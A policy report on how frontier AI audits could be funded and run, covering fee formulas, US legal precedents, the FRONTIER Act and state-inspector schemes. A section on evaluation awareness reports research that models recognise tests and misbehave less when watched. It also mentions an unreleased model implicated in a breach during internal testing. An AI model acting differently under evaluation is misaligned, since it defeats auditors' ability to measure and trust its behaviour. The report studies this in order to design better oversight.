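| Revenue | Total × its revenue ÷ all developers' revenue | Staying small, or earning money in ways that don't count | Book AI income in another part of the group, or give the model away with another product |
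| Training compute | Total × its computation ÷ all developers' computation | Efficient training | Move work into a kind of training that the definition leaves out, or build on someone else's model |
| Number of models | Total × its models ÷ all developers' models | Fewer releases | Call a new model an update |
| Hours of audit work | Hourly rate × hours spent on the developer | Good records and quick answers | Dispute hours, or narrow what the auditor examines |

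A flat fee is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. It makes some sense if every developer takes about the same amount of work to audit, since an auditor has to learn a small developer's systems too. But a flat fee is hardest on the smallest companies.

A fee based on revenue depends heavily on whose revenue counts. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, took in about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. If the law counted the whole group's revenue, Alphabet might pay most of the fee whatever the size of its AI business. If it counted only AI revenue, accountants would have to decide how much of the revenue from a search advertisement to attribute to the AI model that helped display it. Illinois counts affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large, but hasn't said whether it will do the same when it divides the fee among them.

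If a fee is a percentage of revenue, the percentage may have to rise when the definition of revenue goes out of date. This happened with federal telephone subsidies, which phone companies pay for with a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls and some related services. As customers moved to internet services that didn't count, the percentage rose from about 7% in 2001 to more than 36% in 2025. An AI fee that counted only subscriptions could have the same problem if developers started to earn most of their money from advertising or from a share of their customers' profits.

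A fee based on computation would track risk more closely than one based on revenue, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Developers would also be charged for powerful models that they use internally but never sell. But the regulator would have to rely on developers' own records or audit them, and developers treat these figures as trade secrets. If only two developers paid the fee, each could use its own bill to work out the other's total computation.

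The number of models is probably the worst basis for a fee. One company might release a single very dangerous model, while another releases ten small variants that an auditor could examine together. A per-model fee would also give developers a reason to describe big changes as small ones, which could hide the changes that most need a new audit.

Hourly charges match each developer's fee most closely to the work its audit takes. Suppose a $100 million programme had 200 staff who each spent 1,500 hours a year on audits. To recover its full cost through hourly charges, the programme would have to charge $333 an hour, almost the same as the NRC's $337. A developer whose audit took 50,000 hours would owe about $16.7 million. A company that hid documents or answered slowly would pay more, as it should. But the auditor would also have to charge a developer for investigating anything suspicious,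 and the developer would complain if the suspicion proved unfounded. A shared annual fee like the NRC's would be a better way to fund general work, such as research on new tests.

### An illustrative $100 million programme

In the following illustrative example, four invented developers fund a programme that costs $100 million, with $60 million for 200 employees at $300,000 each and $40 million for computing and overheads. The half-and-half formula divides $50 million equally among the developers and the other $50 million in proportion to their revenue.

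| Developer's annual revenue | Flat | By revenue | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million | $37.5 million |
| $40 billion | $25 million | $40 million | $32.5 million |
| $8 billion | $25 million | $8 million | $16.5 million |
| $2 billion | $25 million | $2 million | $13.5 million |

Under the revenue formula, every company pays 0.1% of its revenue. Under the flat fee, the largest developer pays 0.05% of its revenue and the smallest pays 1.25%, which is 25 times the largest one's rate. Mixing the two reduces the gap, but the smallest developer still pays nine times the largest one's rate.

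The definition of revenue can matter more than the choice of formula. If the $8 billion developer belonged to a group with revenue of $400 billion, and the law counted all the group's revenue, its revenue-based fee would rise from $8 million to about $81 million. The largest AI business would then pay about $10 million instead of $50 million.

Now suppose that the largest developer leaves, perhaps because it stops training frontier models, and the programme's costs stay the same.

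| Developer's annual revenue | Flat | By revenue | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $33.3 million | $80 million | $56.7 million |
| $8 billion | $33.3 million | $16 million | $24.7 million |
| $2 billion | $33.3 million | $4 million | $18.7 million |

If the largest developer left, every remaining company's fee would double under the revenue formula and rise by a third under the flat one. Total audit costs would probably fall a little, since nobody would have to audit the company that left. If that saved $15 million, the $40 billion developer would owe $68 million under the revenue formula, still 70% more than before. If the smallest developer left instead, the others' revenue-based fees would rise by only about 2%, but their flat fees would still rise by a third.

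If the two largest developers merged, they would pay one flat fee of $33.3 million instead of two totalling $50 million, and the two smaller developers would make up the difference. Under a revenue-based fee, the merged developer would still pay the $90 million that the two had paid between them.

### Rich payers, small firms and unstable revenue

Under the revenue formula, two companies pay 90% of the programme's costs. If one of them withheld its payment during a lawsuit, the regulator might have to stop hiring or delay audits. Collecting the fee before the year begins or keeping a reserve would help.

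The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, shows the risk of depending on one large payer. It was funded by charges on the savings banks it supervised. Washington Mutual, the largest, provided 12–15% of the agency's revenue, according to a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The agency's examiners recorded hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual, but their superiors did little to make the bank fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

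The fees weren't the only reason, since the agency also generally preferred to leave decisions to bank managers. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their type of licence, and would take their fees with them. An AI developer couldn't switch if there were only one federal regulator, but it would pay a much larger share of its regulator's costs than Washington Mutual did.

The regulator has better incentives if the law fixes the total fees in advance rather than the rate. At a fixed rate of 0.1% of revenue, the four developers would pay $100 million this year. If the regulator suspended a popular model and the industry's revenue fell by 30%, the regulator would lose $30 million. With a fixed total, the suspension would change each developer's share but not the regulator's income.

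Smaller firms need some protection from any formula that includes a large flat fee. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for large developers is equivalent to less than $17 million a year, so a flat fee of $25 million could exceed a company's annual revenue. A company that also met the act's spending threshold could probably afford the fee, but it would pay the same amount as one with thousands of times its revenue.

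Audits are also a fixed cost. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft of the federal legislation, the Great American AI Act, that would have required large developers to get an independent assessment every six months. If each assessment cost $1 million, two a year would take 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.004% for one with $50 billion.

A legislature could exempt the smallest developers, but a company just below the threshold would then have a reason to stay there. A smoother method is to exclude the first part of each developer's revenue. If the formula excluded the first $2 billion, the smallest developer in the example would pay nothing and the next smallest would pay about $6.5 million. The two largest would pay roughly $52 million and $41 million, only slightly more than before.

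AI revenue also changes quickly, so a company's share could double in a year. Averaging revenue over three years would make bills steadier. But a developer whose revenue went from $10 billion to $20 billion to $40 billion would pay as if it had $23.3 billion, leaving slower-growing companies to cover some of its share. A company whose revenue was falling would owe fees on revenue it no longer had.

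### The EU's fee on online platforms

The European Union already charges large technology companies for their own supervision. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, a law on online content, the European Commission recovers its costs from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It estimates the year's costs and divides them broadly as follows:

fee = total cost × the service's average monthly EU users ÷ the users of all the services that pay

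The fee can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income in the previous year. A company with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. The Commission divides any amount left uncovered because of the cap among the companies that haven't reached it. It set the total of all fees for 2023 at about €45 million.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees. Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing, even if they had many users and needed a lot of supervision, so others paid too much. On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies on a narrower ground. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions setting each company's fee. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated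 act, a general measure that the European Parliament and member governments can block.

The companies didn't get their money back immediately. The court rejected their other arguments and kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure. The Commission called this a formal correction and said it would adopt a delegated act and then new fee decisions.

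New York and Illinois could each avoid a similar dispute by putting the whole formula, including how to measure revenue or computation, in a regulation that companies can comment on before the first bills go out.

Basing the fee on the number of users, as the EU does, would work less well for AI developers than for social networks. One business customer might run a model millions of times a day through software that nobody logs in to, and a model used only inside the company has no outside users at all. The EU's profit cap would be a bigger problem, because a developer that spent all its income on training its next model could report a loss and pay nothing, even though it might need more supervision than any other developer.

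### Who controls the money?

A fee doesn't automatically give the regulator more to spend. Congress could collect $100 million from developers and still let CAISI use only $10 million. The explanatory statement for the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, says "up to $10,000,000", so the figure is a ceiling. Congress also limits how much PHMSA can spend from its pipeline fees.

Congress can restrain the regulator by controlling its budget each year, but this also exposes audits to budget disputes unrelated to AI. In November 2026, the government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on December 11, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws generally hold spending near the previous year's level, so a new audit programme might have to wait even if developers had already paid their fees.

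The alternative is a standing fund that the regulator can spend without a new vote each year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency funds itself this way by charging the national banks it supervises. In 2024, the Supreme Court made such funds less vulnerable to legal challenge when it upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. The Court held that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it.

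For AI, a reasonable compromise would be a standing fund with a ceiling set by statute. The legislature could review the ceiling every few years, and auditors could plan work that takes longer than one budget cycle. But a secure budget wouldn't make the regulator independent in other ways. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A fee wouldn't stop the White House from influencing what CAISI publishes.

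### When is a US fee lawful?

CAISI couldn't simply start billing developers for the whole cost of its work. A general federal law lets agencies charge for services, but the Supreme Court limited those charges in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), after the Federal Communications Commission tried to recover all its costs of regulating cable television from the cable companies. The Court held that the law allowed agencies to charge a company only for the value it received, not for work that benefited the public. Under this rule, a developer might have to pay for a test it had asked for, but probably not for an investigation it didn't want.

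Congress can authorise a broader fee if it does so clearly. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), a pipeline company argued that its safety fee was really a tax, because it paid for work that benefited the public, and that Congress had given the transportation secretary too much freedom to set it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fee. It said that even if the fee was a tax, Congress could delegate the details as long as it gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is the same test that applies when Congress delegates its other powers.

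The pipeline law passed that test easily. Congress had specified which companies would pay, which bases the secretary could use to calculate the fee, what the money could fund, and a ceiling on the total. The secretary could choose among formulas but couldn't charge other industries or expand the programme.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned the telephone subsidies described above. The law behind them required the Federal Communications Commission to collect contributions "sufficient" to support universal service, but set no numerical ceiling. The challengers argued that Congress must set a rate or a maximum when it lets an agency raise revenue. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, because the commission couldn't collect more than the programme needed. It also found that the law gave enough guidance on which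 services to support. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that the contributions were taxes and that Congress had to decide how much to raise.

A federal AI fee would look safe under both decisions if Congress specified who pays, the permitted bases for calculating the fee, and the costs it could cover. A numerical cap wouldn't be necessary, but it would make the fee even harder to challenge and would satisfy the dissenters' main objection. The FRONTIER Act's fee covers only registration, so Congress would have to write a broader clause before the Commerce Department could charge developers for audits.

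These rules on delegation apply to Congress. State fees must comply with state constitutions and with the federal Constitution's limits on burdening interstate commerce. In *American Trucking Associations v. Scheiner* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down flat annual charges that Pennsylvania imposed on trucks, because if every state did the same, a truck that crossed many states would pay far more per mile than one that stayed in its home state. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a flat state fee, or one based on its worldwide revenue. New York and Illinois could reply that their fees recover only the cost of administering their own laws, and that this cost doesn't depend much on how many of a developer's customers live in the state.

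## What changes when the audited system is not a fixed physical asset?

PHMSA can charge pipeline companies by the mile because a pipeline stays in place. The pipe also changes slowly enough that last year's inspection is still useful, and engineers agree on how to measure its wall. An AI developer can copy a model in hours, alter it every few weeks, and use it internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Giving an auditor enough access to examine the model properly also creates another place from which thieves could steal it.

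### A model has no single location

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Developers run many copies at once, in their own data centres and in those of cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A customer in Chicago might get one answer from a server in Oregon and the next from a server in Virginia.

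Because a frontier AI system is not a fixed physical asset, a regulator cannot base audit fees on anything like mileage. It could count running copies of the system instead, but that number rises and falls with demand during the day. The regulator also cannot divide inspectors by territory, as the power grid's regional auditors are divided. It would have to assign them by company, wherever the company's computers were.

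Shutting down a model is harder than closing a valve because someone may have copied or adapted it. Under the FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order against a model would also cover versions made by changing its weights, including by merging it with another model. Unless the order said otherwise, it would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them.

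If the public can download a model's weights, an assessment is much more useful before release than after it. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and was running them independently probably wouldn't be bound by the outcome of a later assessment, and officials couldn't find every copy anyway.

Developers still have fixed offices, where auditors can read records and interview staff. Training a frontier model also takes a lot of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days. An inspector could check electricity use and hardware logs to see whether a company had left a large training run out of its records. But an inspector would learn little from a data centre visit about what the finished model could do, and a company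 can split training between sites or use newer, faster chips.

### Four releases between two audits

Anthropic released four models in less than four months in 2025. Suppose an auditor had finished examining the company on July 31 of that year. The table shows how long each new model would have been available before the next audit finished, with audits every six months and every year.

| Model | Release date | Wait for a six-monthly audit | Wait for an annual audit |
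|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 179 days | 360 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 124 days | 305 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | 108 days | 289 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 68 days | 249 days |

An annual audit would have reached Opus 4.1 almost a year late. Even with an audit every six months, the minimum frequency for the biggest developers under the FRONTIER Act, every model would have been in use for at least two months before being audited.

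An annual audit could still check whether Anthropic had followed its own release process for all four models, which is mostly what a compliance audit is for. The models also didn't all need the same attention. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the smallest, under a lighter safety standard than the others.

Brundage and colleagues would replace the single periodic audit with checks at three speeds. Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would track the fastest changes, such as shifts in how a model responds or how the company has configured it. Each finding would list the assumptions it depended on and lapse automatically when one stopped being true. For example, an auditor might clear a model only for as long as a particular filter stayed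 on.

The lapse rule is useful because it makes the developer responsible for getting a new finding. But somebody has to notice that the filter is off, which is difficult without monitoring inside the company.

A bill in Congress would instead require a government review before each release. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before they first release it or deploy it after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

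If all four Anthropic models had been covered, the 30-day reviews of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 would have overlapped by two weeks, because the company released them 16 days apart. With the extensions, the NSA would at one point have been reviewing three Anthropic models, along with other developers' models. The bill would let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline, so a backlog wouldn't delay products, but some models would be released unreviewed.

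### Which changes count?

Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and no auditor could review every change. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Act's examples are releasing the model's weights, adding a feature, and enabling a new way for customers to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes).

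This is a bit circular, since a company has to know something about a change's risk before it can tell whether the risk needs assessing. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Each large developer would also have to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the developer would make the first judgment.

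The developer would have to publish a report, including the results of its risk assessments, before or when it deployed a substantially modified model. The duty would apply to all frontier developers, not only large ones, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The definition has two weak points. The bill uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to third parties, so a developer that gave an internal model access to far more of its own computers might not have made a substantial modification. A company could also separately make ten small changes that would count as substantial if made together. The under secretary could address the second problem by requiring developers to add up changes since the last assessment.

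The rule for out-of-cycle reports is broader, because emerging capabilities or other new information could trigger a report even if nobody had changed the model. An IVO would have to withdraw a favourable finding that no longer held. It would also have to report if its earlier recommendations had become inadequate, or if something the developer had told the government was no longer accurate.

If an IVO reached such a conclusion on October 1, the latest dates would be:

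- October 8: the IVO sends its report to the department and the developer
- October 15: the developer tells the IVO what it will do
- October 22: the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough
- October 29: the developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the department

Four weeks is quick for a regulator, but Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 only 16 days after Sonnet 4.5. A bigger problem is that the four weeks start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, not when the developer makes the change. The bill gives the IVO access to records and systems on request, but it doesn't expressly require the developer to tell the IVO that something has changed, and an IVO is unlikely to request records of a change it doesn't know about. Requiring developers to notify the IVO of certain changes in advance would fix this with little extra work.

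### There is no agreed gauge

A pipeline company can send a tool through a pipe to measure how much of the wall's thickness has been lost to corrosion. A typical magnetic tool is rated to measure this loss to within 10% of the wall's thickness, 80% of the time. For hazardous liquid pipelines that could affect populated or environmentally sensitive areas, federal rules require immediate repair when the loss exceeds 80% of the wall. If the tool reads 75%, an engineer knows the true loss could be over 80% and can dig up the pipe to check.

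Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have no accepted margin of error or pass mark. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them, but said it could no longer rule this out. A less cautious company could have read the same evidence differently, and an auditor would have had trouble proving it wrong.

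A model's score also depends on the tester. Someone who spends a week writing better prompts, or gives the model better software tools, may get it to do things that a quick test missed. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try very hard. A test also has to be replaced with a harder one once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, because it can no longer show which of them is more dangerous.

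A pass mark fixed in law would soon be useless under these conditions, which is one reason Fathom (2026) wants IVOs to choose their own test methods. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to explain how its methods would keep pace with the technology. If two IVOs used different tests, though, nobody could compare the developers they had examined. The government could require every IVO to run a small common set of tests, replaced regularly, and to report how much time and computing power it spent trying to bring out a model's abilities.

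### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a corroded pipe, whose condition doesn't change when an inspector arrives, an AI model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task rather than having a conversation.

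There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety testing, stated that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training which greatly reduced covert rule-breaking in two models also made them reason more about being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

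These measurements cover 2025 models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it notices one, since it could notice without writing that down.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a close precedent from a physical industry. The company programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found high emissions by measuring cars on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. The European Union later added road tests to its laboratory tests.

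For AI, the equivalent of a road test is to study records of what a model did in real work, as Wijk and colleagues did when they read OpenAI's transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Auditors can also make tests more realistic, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. All three methods need much deeper access than a customer has, and an auditor working from real records must also protect the privacy of the people in them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their deception into software, where investigators could eventually find it, but a model could pick up deceptive behaviour in training without anyone at the company intending it.

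### The auditor as a security risk

A careless dam inspector might leak an embarrassing report, but a careless AI auditor with a copy of the weights could leak the whole model. Leaked test results could also be dangerous, for instance if they showed which prompts get past a filter on biological weapons.

Laboratories usually test a physical product by taking a sample away, but this method suits frontier models badly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Sending a copy to each auditor would put the weights on more systems and give more people access.

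The auditor can go to the developer instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material too sensitive for the auditor to see. This would help only if the auditor could trust the AI system, which might be difficult if the developer had built it.

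Developers can also use security rules to hamper an audit. The FRONTIER Act, like the Illinois act, would let a developer ban a compliance auditor from taking notes or copying documents. For an IVO, it would allow only reasonable restrictions, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which is a good rule because readers could see where the audit was incomplete. Oddly, the clause on IVOs doesn't mention cybersecurity or national security, which the clause on compliance auditors lists. Developers would presumably argue instead that the weights are trade secrets.

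The bill would also require the developer and the IVO to keep each unredacted assessment, with its supporting material, for at least five years. An IVO that wrote two reports a year for each of three clients would build up at least 30 sets of sensitive records. These would help the government re-check old findings but would also attract spies. The Commerce Department could reduce the risk by letting an IVO keep its files on a secure government system.

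MeriTalk reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a co-sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances would make private testers easier to trust with classified information about weapons, but wouldn't protect a poorly secured office network. Government agencies have also had serious breaches.

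### Risks that begin before release

An inspector can usually examine a pipeline before its operator fills it with gas, but an AI developer can already be using a frontier model internally while still training and testing it. An auditor who waits for the release date can therefore be too late to examine the model before it is used.

The breach at Hugging Face began during an internal test at OpenAI and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so as written it might not apply to the breach that prompted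 it.

The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from this use every three months, unless the two sides agreed on another schedule. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include loss of control of a model, with no exception for testing. However, a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception hasn't caused a reportable incident. Without this exception, developers would have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

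*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is adding audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. The full text hadn't been released by November 29, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

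An audit schedule could follow events inside the company instead of the release date. The developer might have to notify its auditor when it first lets employees use a new model, gives the model permission to act without approval, or uses it to help train another one. These events are harder for outsiders to see than a product launch, so the auditor would have to check the developer's logs to make sure the developer had reported them all.

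### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union already requires audits of large systems that change all the time. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the biggest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets each of its main duties under the law and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

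The first group of platforms had to comply from late August 2023, and most of their audit reports became public in late November 2024. By then, findings about a platform's first weeks under the law were more than a year old. The reports were detailed, and many identified failures. However, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, and these were often the most important ones.

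The standards for these audits are also vague. The law requires "reasonable" and "proportionate" measures against risks such as harm to public debate, and the Commission's audit rules require the company to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Auditors don't have to accept these benchmarks, but they have few others to use. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors could be captured, because a small number of powerful platforms would choose and pay them.

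Another part of the Digital Services Act dealt better with a sudden change. Article 34 requires a platform to assess risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission demanded the risk assessment, opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days and later promised not to bring them back. The annual audit was not involved. The Commission could act quickly because the law required an assessment before the change and because everyone could see the feature, which wouldn't be true of a change to an internal AI model.

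### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another way of handling software that keeps changing. Normally, the manufacturer of a medical device needs a new review before making a significant change. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without going back to the agency each time.

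According to the FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of scans before release. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

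This lets the regulator concentrate on the testing method, which changes less often than the software. But it works partly because a stroke detector does only one task, and doctors can establish whether a patient had a stroke. A frontier model can do thousands of things. Its developer often can't predict which new abilities a round of training will produce, so nobody could write a complete plan for the next generation of models.

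The method would suit narrower changes that developers make repeatedly. An auditor could approve a plan for updating the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, provided each new version blocked at least as many requests in a secret test as the previous version. The developer could then release updates quickly, and the auditor could check a sample of them later, which would leave the auditor more time for new models.

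### Physical assets change too

The older systems also change. Steel corrodes, which is why federal law generally makes gas companies reassess transmission lines in populated areas at least every seven years. The Merrimack Valley fires started because workers were replacing a pipe. The 737 MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, and NERC's auditors already deal with software that needs checking every 35 days.

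Nuclear regulators have long had their own version of "substantial modification". Under section 50.59 of the NRC's rules, a reactor's owner can change the plant without prior approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. The owner keeps records of its reasoning and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors can then check whether the owner judged the changes correctly. The Commerce Department could borrow much of this structure for AI, but AI developers have nothing as complete as the detailed safety analysis against which a reactor's owner compares each change.

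AI systems change faster than physical assets, but this is a difference of degree, and regulators can handle much of it with more frequent checks and clear rules about which changes need review. The lack of agreed measurements may also be temporary. American engineers didn't publish a common code for building boilers until 1915, after decades of boiler explosions.

Copying is harder for older audit systems to handle. When an inspector finds a crack in a dam, the owner can lower the water and repair it. But if someone has stolen a model's weights before an auditor finds a dangerous ability, the developer can fix only its own copies.

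## Could states inspect AI developers for a federal regulator?

AI models change every few weeks, so a federal regulator would have to examine developers often, and state employees could do some of that work. Some states already inspect interstate pipelines as agents of PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to do the same with AI developers. Legal scholars have written in general terms about dividing AI regulation between the federal government and the states, but the main plans of 2026 rely on federal examiners, private auditors or separate state laws.

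A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act comes closest to putting a state in charge of audits, since it would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also let regulators examine more closely how companies develop models, and might limit the computing resources they can use. But New York would be enforcing its own law, not helping a federal agency enforce a national one. A blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 instead calls for "reverse federalism", in which federal law would codify recent and pending state laws, as summarised by Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

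### How a state-agent system could work

Congress could adapt the pipeline arrangement to AI in seven steps:

1. Congress sets one federal standard and gives a federal regulator the right to enter developers' offices, read records, interview staff and examine systems.
2. A state that wants to take part signs an agreement with the regulator. The agreement names a state agency and lists the developers and tasks it will cover.
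3. State and federal inspectors take the same training. New state inspectors start by working alongside a federal team.
4. State inspectors examine developers on the regulator's schedule, and send their findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time.
5. The regulator repays the state's costs from a fee on developers.
6. The regulator re-examines a sample of the state's work every year and can end the agreement if the work is poor.
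7. The regulator decides whether to punish a violation. If it hasn't acted within 60 days, it must explain why in writing, as PHMSA must.

State inspectors would be best suited to compliance audits. They could check whether a developer had followed its release procedure, reported its incidents and kept unauthorised staff away from the model weights. CAISI or another federal body would still run the tests for dangerous abilities, especially those that involve classified information about weapons.

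Full repayment matters more for AI inspections than for pipeline inspections. Suppose California supplied 20 inspectors at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. If the federal government paid only 58%, about what Alabama's pipeline programme received in 2025, California would have to pay $2.5 million a year for inspections that protect the whole country. Its legislature might well cut that funding in a bad budget year. If developers paid the full $6 million, the inspections would add 6% to the cost of a $100 million federal programme.

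Congress could also share enforcement with the states, for example by letting a state's attorney general sue a developer if the federal regulator has not acted on a state inspector's finding within 60 days. This would make it harder for a federal official to suppress an awkward finding, but a developer might be sued over something the regulator had good reasons to ignore.

### What the law allows

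State participation would have to be voluntary. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made local police check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. The Court held that Congress can't order state or local officers to administer a federal regulatory programme. It had already held in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress can't order states to pass laws.

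Congress can still pay states to help, within limits. In 2012 the Court ruled that the federal government couldn't threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make it expand the programme. That money was over 10% of the average state's budget, and a grant of a few million dollars for AI inspections would be a far smaller share. Congress can also offer states a choice between regulating to federal standards and letting a federal agency do it, which the Court approved for coal mining in 1981.

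A second limit is on the agency's power to delegate decisions. Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission the job of deciding which parts of their networks the big telephone companies had to lease to competitors, and the FCC passed that decision to state commissions. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency can usually delegate decisions to its own staff, but needs Congress's permission to delegate them to outsiders, including states. It reasoned that outside bodies may have different goals from the agency, and that the public would find it harder to tell who was responsible.

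The court did say that an agency may use outsiders to gather facts or give advice. Having a state inspector only report what a developer's records showed would therefore carry fairly low legal risk even without a special law, but the risk would be higher if the inspector decided whether the developer had broken the rules. Congress could remove the doubt in either case by explicitly authorising the agreements, as it did for pipelines.

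It would have to do more than that under the FRONTIER Act. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives private auditors and IVOs access to a developer's staff and systems, but it gives the Commerce Department's own employees no general right to inspect, so the department would have no such right to share with a state. A state university could perhaps apply for a licence as an IVO, since the bill doesn't limit licences to private bodies, but the developer would then choose and pay it like any other IVO.

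### States would enforce the FRONTIER Act but not inspect

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, states could take developers to court but would have no inspectors. This is nearly the reverse of the pipeline arrangement, in which states acting as PHMSA's interstate agents inspect pipelines but can't punish violations.

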